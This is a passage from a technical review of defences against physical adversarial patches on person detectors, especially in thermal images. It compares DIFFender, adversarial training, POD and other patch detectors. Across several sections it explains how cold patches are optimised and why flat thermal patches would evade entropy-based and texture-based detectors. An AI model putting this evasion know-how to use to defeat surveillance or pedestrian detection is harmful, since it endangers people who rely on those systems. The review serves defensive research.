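DIFFender was less successful against natural-looking and large patches. Against RHDE, a static attack that places realistic stickers on the object, it raised Inception-v3's accuracy only from 39.8% to 53.5%. Against AdvP patches, accuracy fell from 88.3% when the patch covered 5% of the image to 56.6% when it covered 15%. Both weaknesses could matter for thermal images, because a plain cool area on a coat looks more like an ordinary sticker than a garish optimised pattern, and adversarial thermal clothing spreads its pattern over most of the body.

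### Later tests of DIFFender

Independent researchers have since tested DIFFender on person detectors, with less impressive results. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared it with other defences on visible-light images, using 11 detectors and a large set of ready-made patches. It raised the average AP for people from 30.74 to 56.23%, the smallest improvement among the nine defences in the main comparison, and lowered YOLOv7's AP from 65.14 to 56.53%. It also took about 12 seconds per image, far too long for live video. Wei and colleagues propose running the quick search on every image and repainting only when it finds a patch, which would save time as long as false alarms are rare.

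Those patches were static, and rankings can change when the attacker adapts. Local gradients smoothing, a 2018 filter that dampens areas with abrupt changes in brightness, reached 71.58% in the same comparison, well ahead of DIFFender. In the adaptive tests by Zhang and colleagues, a standard Faster R-CNN with this filter had an AP of 24.76%, lower than the 36.99% it had with no defence. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks and found that they can largely bypass existing defences, but that defences with complex or random components, a group that includes DIFFender, hold up relatively well.

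*DisPatch* (2025), a newer diffusion-based defence for detectors, supports the view that regenerating parts of an image is hard to evade. It was tested against adaptive attacks with an added objective term that favours patches whose pattern survives regeneration. These attacks still failed against DisPatch. When the new term was weighted heavily, they became weak even against an undefended YOLOv3, whose AP rose to about 76%. Apparently the patch could not both survive regeneration and fool the detector. These experiments also used visible-light images.

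*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* is the only later thermal study that ran DIFFender, which lowered the ASR of the simulated clothing by just 10.27 points, to about 76%. That was more than any simple filter achieved, but far less than the roughly 70-point drop for AIP in 2024. The two results do not contradict each other. The clothing study used the official code and cites the conference version, without mentioning the token or the thermal losses. Its attack also used 36 small squares spread around the body instead of one compact patch, and its detector and confidence threshold were different.

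The Fourier-shapes study cites the 2025 journal edition of DIFFender but tested its patches only against Gaussian blur, JPEG compression and detector retraining. The universal cold patch and the patch for infrared vision-language models were tested against watermarking and adversarial training. None of these studies tested the infrared version of DIFFender or optimised a thermal patch against either version.

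## Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the images it receives. The developer trains the detector on patched images, with the people still labelled as people. All the extra computing happens during training, so the finished detector runs as fast as before. The developer needs access to the model's weights, a set of training images and an attack to train on. The choice of attack matters a lot, because the detector may learn to withstand only the attacks used in training.

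### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the detector's average loss on clean images. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst patch that an attacker could apply:

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over p of J( f_w( A(p, x) ), y ) ]

Here f_w is the detector with weights w, A(p, x) is the patched image, y gives the people's true locations, and J is the loss. With the weights fixed, an inner step searches for the patch that raises the loss most. An outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the patched image. Training alternates between the two steps many thousands of times, so the patch keeps changing as the detector improves.

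Developers cannot find the worst patch exactly, so they approximate it. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that has changed too much back within the allowed limit, and repeats. If this search is weak, the detector trains only on weak patches, and an attacker with a better search may still defeat it.

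A version of adversarial training that takes less compute creates the patched images once, adds them to the training data and retrains the detector. The patches are not updated as the detector learns, so the training does not search for the detector's remaining weaknesses.

### What changes for patches

Researchers first developed adversarial training for faint changes to the whole image, typically at most 4 or 8 of the 255 grey levels at any pixel. A patch can change pixels far more, but only inside a limited area, so the search for attacks during training must also cover the patch's location, size and shape. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked through these choices for visible-light detectors in *PBCAT*.

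Optimising a patch's location during training takes a lot of computation. One earlier method, designed for classifiers, tries t positions for the patch and then takes k steps to optimise its pattern. *PBCAT* calculates that, with n people in the image, this would take n(t + k) passes through the network for each update of the weights, or 100 passes for five people, ten positions and ten steps. Fixing the patch's position relative to the person would take less computation, but the detector could then learn to locate people from the patch instead of the body. Li and colleagues therefore place their training patches at random.

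A detector trained on small patches is poorly prepared for clothing that covers most of the body, but a very large training patch hides so much of the person that the detector has little left to learn from. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the training patches in one version of their method, average precision (AP) fell from 78.3% to 63.4% against patches and from 50.8% to 24.6% against patterned clothing.

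Shape probably matters more in thermal images than in colour photographs. AIP patches differ from one another only in shape and position, so training on textured squares would include few similar examples.

These choices lead to overfitting because the loss penalises only failures on the patches that occur in training. The detector can lower the loss by learning to ignore one kind of pattern, or to treat it as a sign that a person is present, and still depend just as much on the features that other patches suppress. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, training on square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4% against a newly optimised patch, no better than the 37.3% of an ordinarily trained detector. AP was below 2% against two kinds of adversarial clothing.

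### UPPA, a universal cold patch

The most detailed thermal test of adversarial training against a patch concerns UPPA (Universal Physical Patch Attack), the universal cold patch of Hu and colleagues. Its pattern is a grid of blocks with smoothly curved edges, which appear dark in a thermal image. The attacker's program chooses which blocks are present and how their edges bend. It looks for the pattern

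p* = argmin over p of E₍ₓ,ₜ₎ [ c( t( A(p, x) ) ) ]

where c is the detector's confidence in the person and t is a random transformation that imitates folds in clothing, changes of scale and position, and camera noise.

The program uses particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of candidate patterns and moves each one towards the best version of itself so far and towards the best pattern in the population. The attack is black-box because it needs only the detector's confidence scores.

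Hu and colleagues tested UPPA on nine detectors and five thermal datasets. The average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 52.59% on M3FD, which has varied weather, to 77.90% on MFNet, a set of paired visible and thermal street scenes. In physical tests against YOLOv3, the ASR was 100% at distances up to 6 metres, 85.29% at 8.4 metres, and 92.59% overall.

Results varied widely between detectors. The table gives ASRs on the FLIR driving dataset for a pattern optimised on the detector under test and for one optimised on YOLOv3.

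| Detector | Type | Optimised on this detector (%) | Optimised on YOLOv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Convolutional | 89.91 | 60.20 |
| YOLOF | Convolutional | 86.45 | 63.29 |
| Mask R-CNN | Convolutional | 85.05 | 58.76 |
| Libra R-CNN | Convolutional | 75.00 | 57.73 |
| YOLOv3 | Convolutional | 62.42 | – |
| RetinaNet | Convolutional | 44.30 | 46.24 |
| YOLOX | Convolutional | 42.14 | 35.42 |
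| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 23.24 | 26.25 |
| DETR | Transformer | 20.20 | 14.30 |

The YOLOv3 pattern averaged about 54% on the other convolutional detectors and 20% on the two transformers. A convolutional network detects a person by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, whereas a transformer can compare distant parts of the image directly. Hu and colleagues suggest that comparing distant parts dilutes the effect of a local disturbance. However, the transformers also resisted patterns optimised on them directly, so the low average may reflect their general resistance to this attack more than poor transfer.

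The transfer rates probably overstate how often the pattern would hide a random pedestrian from other detectors. Hu and colleagues apparently counted only people whom the pattern had already hidden from YOLOv3, and these people may be easier to hide from any detector. The rates fit fractions of a group of at most 98 people, and the success rate on YOLOv3 was 62.42%, or 98 out of 157.

Transformer detectors do not provide reliable protection against patches. On LLVIP, UPPA reached 72.22% against Deformable DETR. In Li and colleagues' visible-light tests, where the attacker used gradients, the transformer DN-DETR had an AP of 2.4% against a patch, compared with 37.3% for Faster R-CNN.

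### Retraining YOLOv3 against UPPA

Hu and colleagues tested adversarial training on YOLOv3 and MFNet, a pairing on which the attack worked especially well. They retrained the detector on a five-to-one mix of UPPA and clean images. They then tested the original pattern on the retrained detector and reran the search to find a new pattern for it.

| Test | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.21 |
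| Retrained detector, original pattern | 28.16 |
| Retrained detector, newly optimised pattern | 36.89 |
| Watermarking defence, with the patch's location known | 66.09 |

Retraining did far better than the watermarking repair. It also held up well when the attacker adapted, since the new pattern's success rate was less than nine percentage points higher than the original's. Even that gain could easily be due to chance, because the two percentages fit a sample of only 103 people, of whom the original pattern hid 29 and the new one 38.

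The retrained detector may be less robust than this suggests. The adaptive attack used the same kind of curved blocks as the training images, so it tested only whether the detector had learned to handle that family rather than a single pattern. Hu and colleagues did not test the retrained detector against warm blocks, AIP's solid shapes or patterned clothing.

The search was also fairly weak. It evaluated about 550 candidate patterns in its standard configuration, and on the FLIR data it beat random sampling by only seven points (62.42% to 55.41%). An attacker who could compute gradients or run a longer search might find a pattern that degrades detection much more.

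It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the adversarial images. The original YOLOv3 was trained on FLIR images, and the paper does not specify which clean images were used in retraining. If they came from MFNet, retraining would have made the detector more familiar with the test scenes, regardless of any patches. The figures give this some support, because the undefended results fit a sample of 87 people and the test counts only people whom the detector finds without a patch. The retrained version may therefore have recognised more people to begin with. Retraining a second detector on clean images or on randomly arranged blocks would have settled the question. Hu and colleagues also give no clean accuracy or false-alarm rate for the retrained model.

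Results vary widely between experiments. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, retraining lowered the ASR of the simulated clothing on YOLOv9 by only 11.28 points, to 75.10%, even though the attacker did not re-optimise the pattern. This was still the best of the seven defences tested. The training mix may explain the small drop, since only one image in ten was adversarial, compared with five-sixths in the UPPA training set. The clothing also covers the body from every side, which leaves less of the person visible.

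In a separate study by Hu and colleagues, retraining a vision-language model cut the original patch's attack success rate to 15.33%, but re-optimising the patch raised it back to 78.00%. Results from one detector, one dataset and one attack family can therefore show that retraining is worth trying against a known type of patch, but not how much protection it would give elsewhere.

### PBCAT: strong patches and faint noise together

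PBCAT (Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training), which Li and colleagues presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, tries to prevent overfitting by training on two kinds of change at once. The total change to an image is

δ = δ_p ⊙ M + δ_g

where δ_p is a strong change inside a patch, M a mask that selects parts of the patch, and δ_g a faint change to the whole image. During training, the program repeats the following steps.

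1. For each labelled object, it places a square patch near the centre with a probability of 50%. The patch's width is about 28% of the diagonal of the object's box.
2. It divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 where changes to the pixels affect the loss most.
3. It changes pixels in those squares by up to 64 of the 255 levels, and pixels anywhere in the image by up to 4.
4. It uses a single pass through the network to compute the gradients for both the image changes and the weights, then updates both. Each batch of images goes through eight times, so the changes build up as they would in a longer search.

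The faint noise reaches areas that no training patch covers, and it leaves enough of the person visible for the detector to learn from. Li and colleagues had found that large, unrestricted patches hid too much of the person for the detector to learn from.

The detector was a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, and tested on people. AdvPatch is a printed patch. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover whole outfits, and AdvCaT resembles camouflage. The clothing tests used computer-rendered people in photographed scenes. AdvOD is an earlier method that trains only on faint changes to the whole image. The table gives average precision (AP) in per cent.

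| Training | Photographs, no attack | AdvPatch | Rendered people, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

All of these attacks were adaptive, and the attacker had full access to the trained detector. Adversarial training adds no cleaning step that could block gradients, so the attacks didn't need an approximation such as BPDA. Li and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on ten other defences, including image cleaning and patch detection, and none kept AP above 6.0% against either kind of clothing.

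The result against clothing is more impressive because PBCAT's training included no clothing patterns. Training with patches alone gave an AP of 1.6% against AdvTexture, and adding the faint noise raised it to 24.9%. Selecting the most sensitive squares raised it to 63.3%, although the main comparison lists 60.2% for the same method.

This protection varied by detector. A transformer trained with PBCAT reached 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture. FCOS, a convolutional detector, showed the reverse pattern, with 26.0% against AdvCaT and 55.1% against AdvTexture. The settings also had a large effect. Keeping 70% of the squares instead of 50% lowered Faster R-CNN's AP against AdvTexture to 19.0%. Li and colleagues compared settings on the same attacks they used for the main results, so those results may be somewhat better than they would be against a new attack.

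Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy for people in photographs by less than one point, and rendered people were easier to detect after either kind of adversarial training. On eight graphics processors, PBCAT took 44 hours to train Faster R-CNN and 48 to train the transformer, compared with 34 and 32 for AdvOD. These times are moderate for a one-time procedure, but they exclude preparing a suitable starting network. PBCAT starts with a backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features, that other researchers had already trained adversarially on more than a million photographs. *PBCAT* leaves out the YOLO family because no such backbone was available for it.

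All of this evidence comes from visible light. The physical evidence is also weaker than the digital evidence because it consists of four existing videos of people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing, which the attackers designed before PBCAT existed. The trained detector found the wearers in most frames.

A thermal version of PBCAT would first need a robust backbone for YOLO detectors, which most thermal studies use. PBCAT also trains on patches made of moderate, pixel-by-pixel changes, whereas a thermal patch can be a large, uniformly dark area, so the inner search would probably have to include flat shapes with much greater contrast.

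### Thermal and RGB-T equivalents

No thermal or RGB-T counterpart to PBCAT appears to exist yet. Adv-POD adds adversarial training to the patch-detection method of Strack and colleagues, so it belongs with the detection defences. The closest method for ordinary thermal detectors is KGAT, from *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which trains on faint changes to the whole image, without patches. It also uses the fact that some kinds of object are usually brighter than others in thermal images, even when the weather changes their absolute brightness.

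For each training image, KGAT ranks the object classes by their average grey value, once using the true boxes and once using the boxes the detector predicts. It measures the agreement between the two rankings with the Spearman correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The detection loss for the image then receives the weight

w = 1 − log(1 + 0.5ρ)

An image with the order reversed gets almost three times the weight of one with the correct order (1.69 to 0.59). A second weight is slightly higher for images whose classes keep the same order throughout the dataset.

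The next table shows YOLOv8's AP on thermal images from FLIR, averaged over object classes, in per cent. The attack changes each pixel by at most 8 levels. MTD is a plain form of adversarial training, and SALC is a newer method that also modifies the network.

| Training | No attack | Faint noise attack | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.7 | 7.9 | 46.6 |
| MTD | 45.1 | 38.2 | 35.6 |
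| SALC | 59.2 | 45.2 | 38.4 |
| SALC with KGAT | 63.6 | 52.9 | 44.4 |

Clean accuracy fell much more here than in the PBCAT tests, by almost 24 points with MTD and by five with even the best version. All three adversarially trained detectors also did worse than the ordinary one on blurred images, a practical concern because thermal cameras often produce soft images of distant people. KGAT itself added little computation. It lengthened each pass through the training data from 313 to 325 seconds on M3FD and did not slow down the finished detector.

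Zhao and colleagues also tested the trained detectors against AIP, a type of attack not used in training. As in the original AIP tests, AP was 100% before the attack. With SALC and KGAT, AIP had an ASR of 65.63% and reduced AP to 35.61%. With SALC alone, the ASR was about 71%. AIP normally optimises its shape against the detector under test, so these attacks were presumably adaptive.

The brightness ranking offers limited help against a patch. Faint noise of 8 levels can shift a person's average grey value by at most 8. A patch that covers 15% of the person and is 150 levels darker than the body shifts it by more than 22, which could be enough to change the person's place in the ranking. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that performance drops when the usual order of grey values changes, for example when a hot object covers a large area.

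The only result for RGB-T detectors is discouraging. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* tested its clothing against eight defences, including adversarial training, and the attack success rate stayed at 70% or higher against each.

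## Detecting the patch

Adversarial training helps a detector find a person despite a patch, but it does not reveal that a patch is present. A patch detector locates the patch, as the first half of DIFFender does. Researchers designed most other patch detectors for the busy texture of colour patches. A plain thermal patch is easier to confuse with a cold bag or a wet sleeve.

### How POD works

Strack and colleagues designed patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD) to find people in thermal images. They noted that nobody had tested thermal patches against a defence made for patches. Tests of HCB had used only undefended detectors, and tests of AIP had used only defences against faint changes to the whole image.

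POD trains a single network to detect both people and patches. The program prepares each training image as follows.

1. It chooses at random how many squares to add.
2. It gives each square a random size, rotation and position, so a square may land on a person or on the background.
3. It fills each square in one of three ways: with black (an "erase" patch), with the original pixels after swapping light and dark, or with random noise.
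4. It labels every square as a "patch" and keeps the labels of all the people, including those it has partly covered.

The classification part of the training loss is

0.9 · L_human + 0.1 · L_patch

where L_human and L_patch measure classification errors on people and on patches. The weights stop the many added squares from dominating the training. They also mean that an error on a patch counts for only a ninth as much as an error on a person.

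Strack and colleagues took a YOLOv5 detector pre-trained on colour photographs and trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 1,169 thermal images from FLIR, which show 1,810 people. They digitally pasted the test patches into the 84 images of the test set, which show 154 people. The 97 images for AIP came from CVC-14, another pedestrian dataset, and show one person each.

### Results of POD and Adv-POD

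Strack and colleagues also built Adv-POD, which replaces the random squares with optimised patches. It generates and stores a new patch every 15 epochs, starting at the fifth. Training then pastes randomly chosen patches from this collection at random sizes and positions. Over 50 epochs, the detector learns from only about three different patches.

The table gives AP for detecting people, where 1 is perfect. AdvPatch is a visible-light patch with texture too fine to reproduce as heat. The last column compares training time with that of ordinary training.

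| Training | No patch | Random noise | AdvPatch | HCB | AIP (CVC-14) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1× |
| POD without the patch class | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1× |
| POD | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1× |
| Adv-POD without the patch class | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 5× |
| Adv-POD | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 5× |

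POD more than doubled AP against HCB and raised it from 0.50 to 0.91 against AIP, without extra training time. On images without a patch, it also did slightly better than ordinary training. Strack and colleagues suggest that training on partly covered people makes the detector use more parts of the body.

Adding the patch class raised the score by 28 points against AdvPatch and about 11 against HCB. It did not help against AIP, where the version without it scored two points higher. Perhaps the extra class helps the network separate a patch's texture from the person behind it, which would matter less for a patch with no texture.

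Adding the patch class to Adv-POD lowered AP by three to six points against every patch. Strack and colleagues suspect overfitting, because a network trained to locate patches can memorise the few in its training data. Adv-POD without the patch class had the best results under attack, but it beat POD by less than three points on HCB and AIP, the two patches an attacker could build. That gain is small for five times the training time, and this version cannot report patches.

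Strack and colleagues also trained POD with each type of square alone. With only black squares, AP was 0.41 against AdvPatch, 0.69 against HCB and 0.90 against AIP. With only inverted squares, it was 0.78, 0.79 and 0.92, about as good as with the full mixture. Strack and colleagues attribute the weaker result for black squares to their lack of texture. But black squares alone produced 33 of the 40 AP points that POD gained against HCB. Much of the protection against buildable patches seems to come from learning to recognise partly hidden people, regardless of what hides them.

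### Are thermal patches weaker than believed?

Strack and colleagues conclude from these results that the leading infrared patches "are not as effective as previously believed". Against POD, HCB lowered AP only about four points more than random noise did. They infer that most of HCB's remaining damage came from covering the body, and little from its optimised pattern.

Whether this follows depends on which detector the attacker used to optimise the patches. If the attacker optimised each patch against the POD-trained detector, the attack algorithm searched that detector and found little weakness to exploit. If the attacker optimised the patches against the ordinary detector and reused them, the result shows only that these patches transfer poorly to a detector with different training. The paper does not specify which detector was used. It refers only to "the human detector" and never describes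 an attack that takes the defence into account.

Strack and colleagues give two more reasons for confidence. The first is that digital patches are an upper bound on attack strength, because changes in lighting, pose and materials weaken a physical copy. This is reasonable for any particular patch, but it does not rule out a better design. The second is that POD withstands AdvPatch, which degrades an ordinary detector more than HCB does. However, POD did slightly worse against HCB (0.76) than against AdvPatch (0.79), so a patch's strength against an undefended detector does not reliably predict its strength against a defended one.

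Later retraining experiments also make the general claim doubtful, because the universal cold patch and the simulated thermal clothing still hid many people from retrained detectors. Neither experiment tested POD, but both attacks differ from the compact patches that Strack and colleagues tested. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that HCB and AIP, as Strack and colleagues ran them, are much less effective against a detector trained on random squares.

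### High entropy and dense edges

Other methods search for a particular sign of a patch and can work with an existing detector. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, used entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixels in an area are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. Entropy is 0 bits if every pixel is the same, and 8 bits if all 256 values are equally common. In windows of 50 × 50 pixels, adversarial patches had at least 30% higher average entropy than natural photographs.

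Jedi slides a small window across the image and calculates the entropy at each position. It keeps areas above the threshold

μ + (w₁ + w₂) · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images. The weight w₁ sets how cautious the defence is, and w₂ adapts the threshold to the current image. Jedi then discards scattered spots, since these usually come from ordinary edges. A small neural network called an autoencoder, trained on likely patch shapes, turns the remaining fragments into a complete mask. Finally, Jedi fills the masked area from its surroundings.

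On indoor photographs of people, Jedi raised AP under attack from 39.60% to 88.21%, close to the 91.47% without a patch. On outdoor photographs, which contain more natural clutter, it raised AP only from 12.17% to 28.03%, compared with 53.22% without a patch.

A uniform thermal patch has zero entropy. One with two grey levels has at most one bit, although camera noise and blur would add some. Such a patch would be among the parts of the image that Jedi is least likely to flag. Tarchoun and colleagues concluded that low-entropy patches are too weak to matter. When they limited a patch to a fixed entropy during optimisation by merging similar colours, its success rate fell from 64% to 8%. They suggest that a patch may need high entropy because it has to fit a lot of information into a small area.

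AIP is a clear counterexample for thermal detectors, because its patch is effective with only one grey value. The patch's effect comes from its outline and position, which entropy inside the patch does not measure. Tarchoun and colleagues ran their experiment on an image classifier, whereas AIP fits each patch to one person and only needs to lower a detection score. The experiment's lower entropy limit was 5 bits, far more than a patch with two grey levels can have. Tarchoun and colleagues did not test Jedi on thermal images.

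Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) describe a similar approach that looks for areas with many edges and details. They tested it on two visible-light datasets. Its masks overlapped the true patches with an IoU of over 88% on photographs, including some of printed patches. A smooth thermal patch has an edge around its outline, but so do ordinary objects such as backpacks and windows.

### Learned patch detectors

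A developer can train a network to learn what patches look like from patched images, instead of choosing a sign to look for in advance. *Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trains a segmentation network, which marks each pixel as patch or background. Training starts with 55,000 images carrying patches optimised against an object detector, then continues with new patches generated to fool the segmentation network itself.

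The network may still miss part of a patch, so SAC completes the shape. It compares the network's mask with every square of side s and covers each square that differs from the mask in at most γs² pixels. It repeats this for several possible sizes and merges the results. This guarantees that SAC covers the entire patch if the patch is a square of one of these sizes and the network's errors stay within the limit. For example, with γ = 0.1 and a patch of 100 × 100 pixels, the network can mislabel up to 1,000 pixels.

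On everyday photographs, a patch of this size lowered a Faster R-CNN detector's AP, averaged over object classes, from 49.0% to 14.4%. SAC raised it to 45.0%. Against an attacker who knew about SAC, AP was 18.7% with the segmentation network before the extra training, 40.5% after it, and 44.0% when shape completion was added.

SAC performed poorly on patches unlike its training examples. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it located every noise-like patch, but at most 1.33% of the patches in five of the six sets of patches made to look like natural pictures. SAC was trained on noisy squares, so it would probably also miss a smooth thermal shape. Liu and colleagues tested it on everyday photographs and overhead images, but not on thermal images.

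Retraining may help. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection of patches, AP in tests with an adversarial cloak left out of training rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. A developer could train a thermal version on flat shapes in the same way, but would also need many images of ordinary cold and warm objects, because a flat adversarial shape differs from them only in outline and position.

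*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a YOLOv5 network to detect only patches, including those that resemble natural pictures, such as a dog. The method assumes that the harmful part of a patch lies mainly in fine detail, while the natural appearance lies in the broader shapes. During training, NAPGuard processes a sharpened copy of each image and penalises differences between the network's features for the copy and the original. This encourages the network to rely on details that appear in both. Before searching a new image, NAPGuard lightly blurs areas that stand out in a smoothed version of it, to weaken the natural content.

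On a mixture of patch types, NAPGuard detected patches with an AP of 92.24%, compared with 76.84% for the same network with ordinary training. The change to training produced nearly all of this gain, since AP was 91.89% without the blurring step. Wu and colleagues also trained one network to detect both patches and ordinary objects, as in Ad-YOLO, a 2021 method on which Adv-POD is based. This network's AP for patches was only 54.88%. POD also uses one network for both tasks, so it may detect patches less reliably than a separate detector would.

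A flat thermal patch contains little of the fine detail that NAPGuard emphasises. The blurring step selects unusually bright, broad areas, so it could also affect a warm patch. However, Zheng and colleagues question whether fine detail is the deciding factor. They found that natural-looking patches differ little from others in fine detail, and attribute the difficulty to training data that cover too few kinds of patch. If they are right, a NAPGuard-style detector could work on thermal images after training on suitable examples. Wu and colleagues did not test this, as their dataset contains only visible-light images.

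### Signs that do not depend on texture

PAD tries to find a patch without any examples of patches. It looks for areas that seem unrelated to their surroundings, and for areas whose image quality differs from the rest. To measure the first property, PAD calculates the mutual information between a window A and each neighbouring window B:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. To measure image quality, PAD saves the image again with JPEG compression at several strengths and records how much each pixel changes. A pasted patch often has a different compression history from the photograph around it, so it changes by a different amount.

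PAD combines the two maps with equal weight, keeps roughly the highest fifth of the values and removes isolated spots. It then uses Segment Anything, a general model that divides an image into regions, to find exact boundaries. If suspicious pixels cover more than half of a region, PAD fills the entire region with black.

PAD located 65 to 86% of printed patches and 31 to 81% of natural-looking ones, usually far more than SAC or Jedi. Against one natural-looking patch, PAD raised YOLOv3's AP from 42.36% to 87.38%.

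A uniform thermal patch has zero entropy, so its mutual information with any neighbour is also zero. Jing and colleagues describe low mutual information as the sign of a patch, but their published formula for PAD uses the mutual information itself as the suspicion score and keeps high values. Taken literally, the formula would not flag a uniform patch. With the score reversed, PAD would flag the patch along with any blank wall or stretch of road.

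The compression test has a similar problem. JPEG preserves uniform areas almost exactly, and a physical patch passes through the same camera as the rest of the scene, so the two share a compression history. Jing and colleagues expect this cue to be weaker for physical patches. Segment Anything might outline a thermal patch well, but it would outline a torso or a bag just as well. Jing and colleagues tested only visible-light images.

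Kim, Yu and Ro (2022), in *Defending Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detection via Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy*, instead add a module to the detector that finds and suppresses the patch's "feature energy" in the network's internal calculations. This ties the defence to a particular detector, whereas PAD can work with any. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the module's AP for locating patches was 54.70% on an adversarial T-shirt but 9.36% on the full mixture, partly because it marked many areas without a patch.

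The effect of a smooth thermal patch on feature energy is hard to predict. A garish printed patch may produce unusually strong internal signals, but a cool area on a coat could work by weakening the signals that indicate a person. AdvDyn is designed to move a person's features towards those of the background, which might leave little excess energy to detect. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Jing and colleagues report a thermal test of the feature-energy method.

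### Locating a patch and restoring the person

Zheng and colleagues' visible-light benchmark compares several of these methods under the same conditions. The table gives AP for people, in per cent, against the benchmark's static patches. "Lowest" is the worst result for any combination of detector and patch. NutNet, a 2024 method, learns to reproduce clean pieces of an image and masks any piece it reproduces badly.

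| Defence | Average with patch | Lowest with patch | No patch | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 s |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.5 s |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 32 s |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 s |

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches. A defence can disable a patch by covering enough of it, even if the covered area doesn't match the patch's outline. A close match can still leave the detector with too little evidence of a person. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by how well the detector finds people once the defence has been applied.

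These rankings may not hold for thermal images. NutNet, for instance, depends on patches being hard for its network to reproduce, and a flat grey area is about the easiest thing to reproduce.

### Alarm, masking and repair

The simplest response to a detected patch is to raise an alarm. In a guarded building, that may be enough, because someone can check the camera feed. An alarm alone is less useful to a car, which has to know where the pedestrian is. Jing and colleagues make this criticism of DetectorGuard, which raises an alarm but leaves the patch in place, so the detector stops working properly during an attack. POD can report people and patches together.

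A defender can also use a repair to detect an attack. *SpaNN* (2025) adapts Jedi to classify both the original image and the repaired one, and to report an attack only if the two answers differ. A textured curtain would then cause no alarm as long as covering it leaves the answer unchanged. For a thermal person detector, the equivalent sign of an attack would be a person who is detected only after the repair. The search would still have to find the smooth patch first.

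Masking replaces the suspected area with a constant value, usually black. Liu and colleagues argue that this loses nothing when a physical patch already hides everything behind it. Zheng and colleagues found that on photographs, black worked better than grey and inpainting gave mixed results, but the choice made little difference overall.

The choice probably matters more for thermal images. Most show cold areas as black, so filling a cold patch with black would change its exact grey value but leave a dark shape with nearly the same outline in the same place. AIP optimises only the shape and its position. Repair might avoid this problem, but the watermarking defence often failed to restore the person even when given the patch's location.

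Masking works better if the detector has learned to recognise people with parts missing. Liu and colleagues suggest training the detector further on images with randomly placed black blocks. POD's black squares provide the same kind of training, so a defender could combine a POD-trained detector with a separate program that finds and masks patches. None of these studies tested that combination on thermal images.

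### The cost of mistakes

A mask that is too large can hide the person along with the patch. To avoid leaving a harmful strip, SAC covers every square that might be the patch, but this removes more of the image. PAD fills a whole region when just over half of it looks suspicious, so nearly half of the blackened area may be harmless. If the region is a coat, the mask covers the entire torso. Small or distant figures are especially vulnerable because a few extra pixels cover a larger share of the body.

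False detections can also hide people who wear no patch. In the benchmark, Jedi lowered AP on images without a patch by almost five points. PAD lowered it by just over one point on average but by five on YOLOv7. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard barely changed it.

However, AP for people reflects only mistakes that disturb the detection of a person. If a defence mistakes a window for a patch and masks it, AP may not change, but an alarm would still go off. A camera that processes ten images per second processes 864,000 a day, so if 0.1% of them caused a false alarm, a guard would receive 864 false alarms every day. Requiring the patch to appear in several consecutive images would help with brief errors, but not with a cold pipe that stays in view for hours.

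Strack and colleagues show examples of POD correctly marking patches, but they report AP only for people. They don't report what share of patches POD found or its rate of false alarms. POD was trained partly on plain black squares that resemble ordinary cold objects, and its loss gives little weight to mistakes about patches. Its results therefore support using it to find people behind a patch, but don't establish whether its patch alarm is accurate enough to use.

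## Combining visible and thermal sensors

The defences described so far each work on a single image. A second camera gives the model evidence that the patch may not affect. Printed colours usually leave little trace in a thermal image, and a cold pad inside a jacket does not appear in a photograph, so a patch designed for one camera tends to barely change the other camera's image. According to *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, the security of visible-thermal (RGB-T) detectors received little attention because people commonly assumed these detectors were relatively robust.

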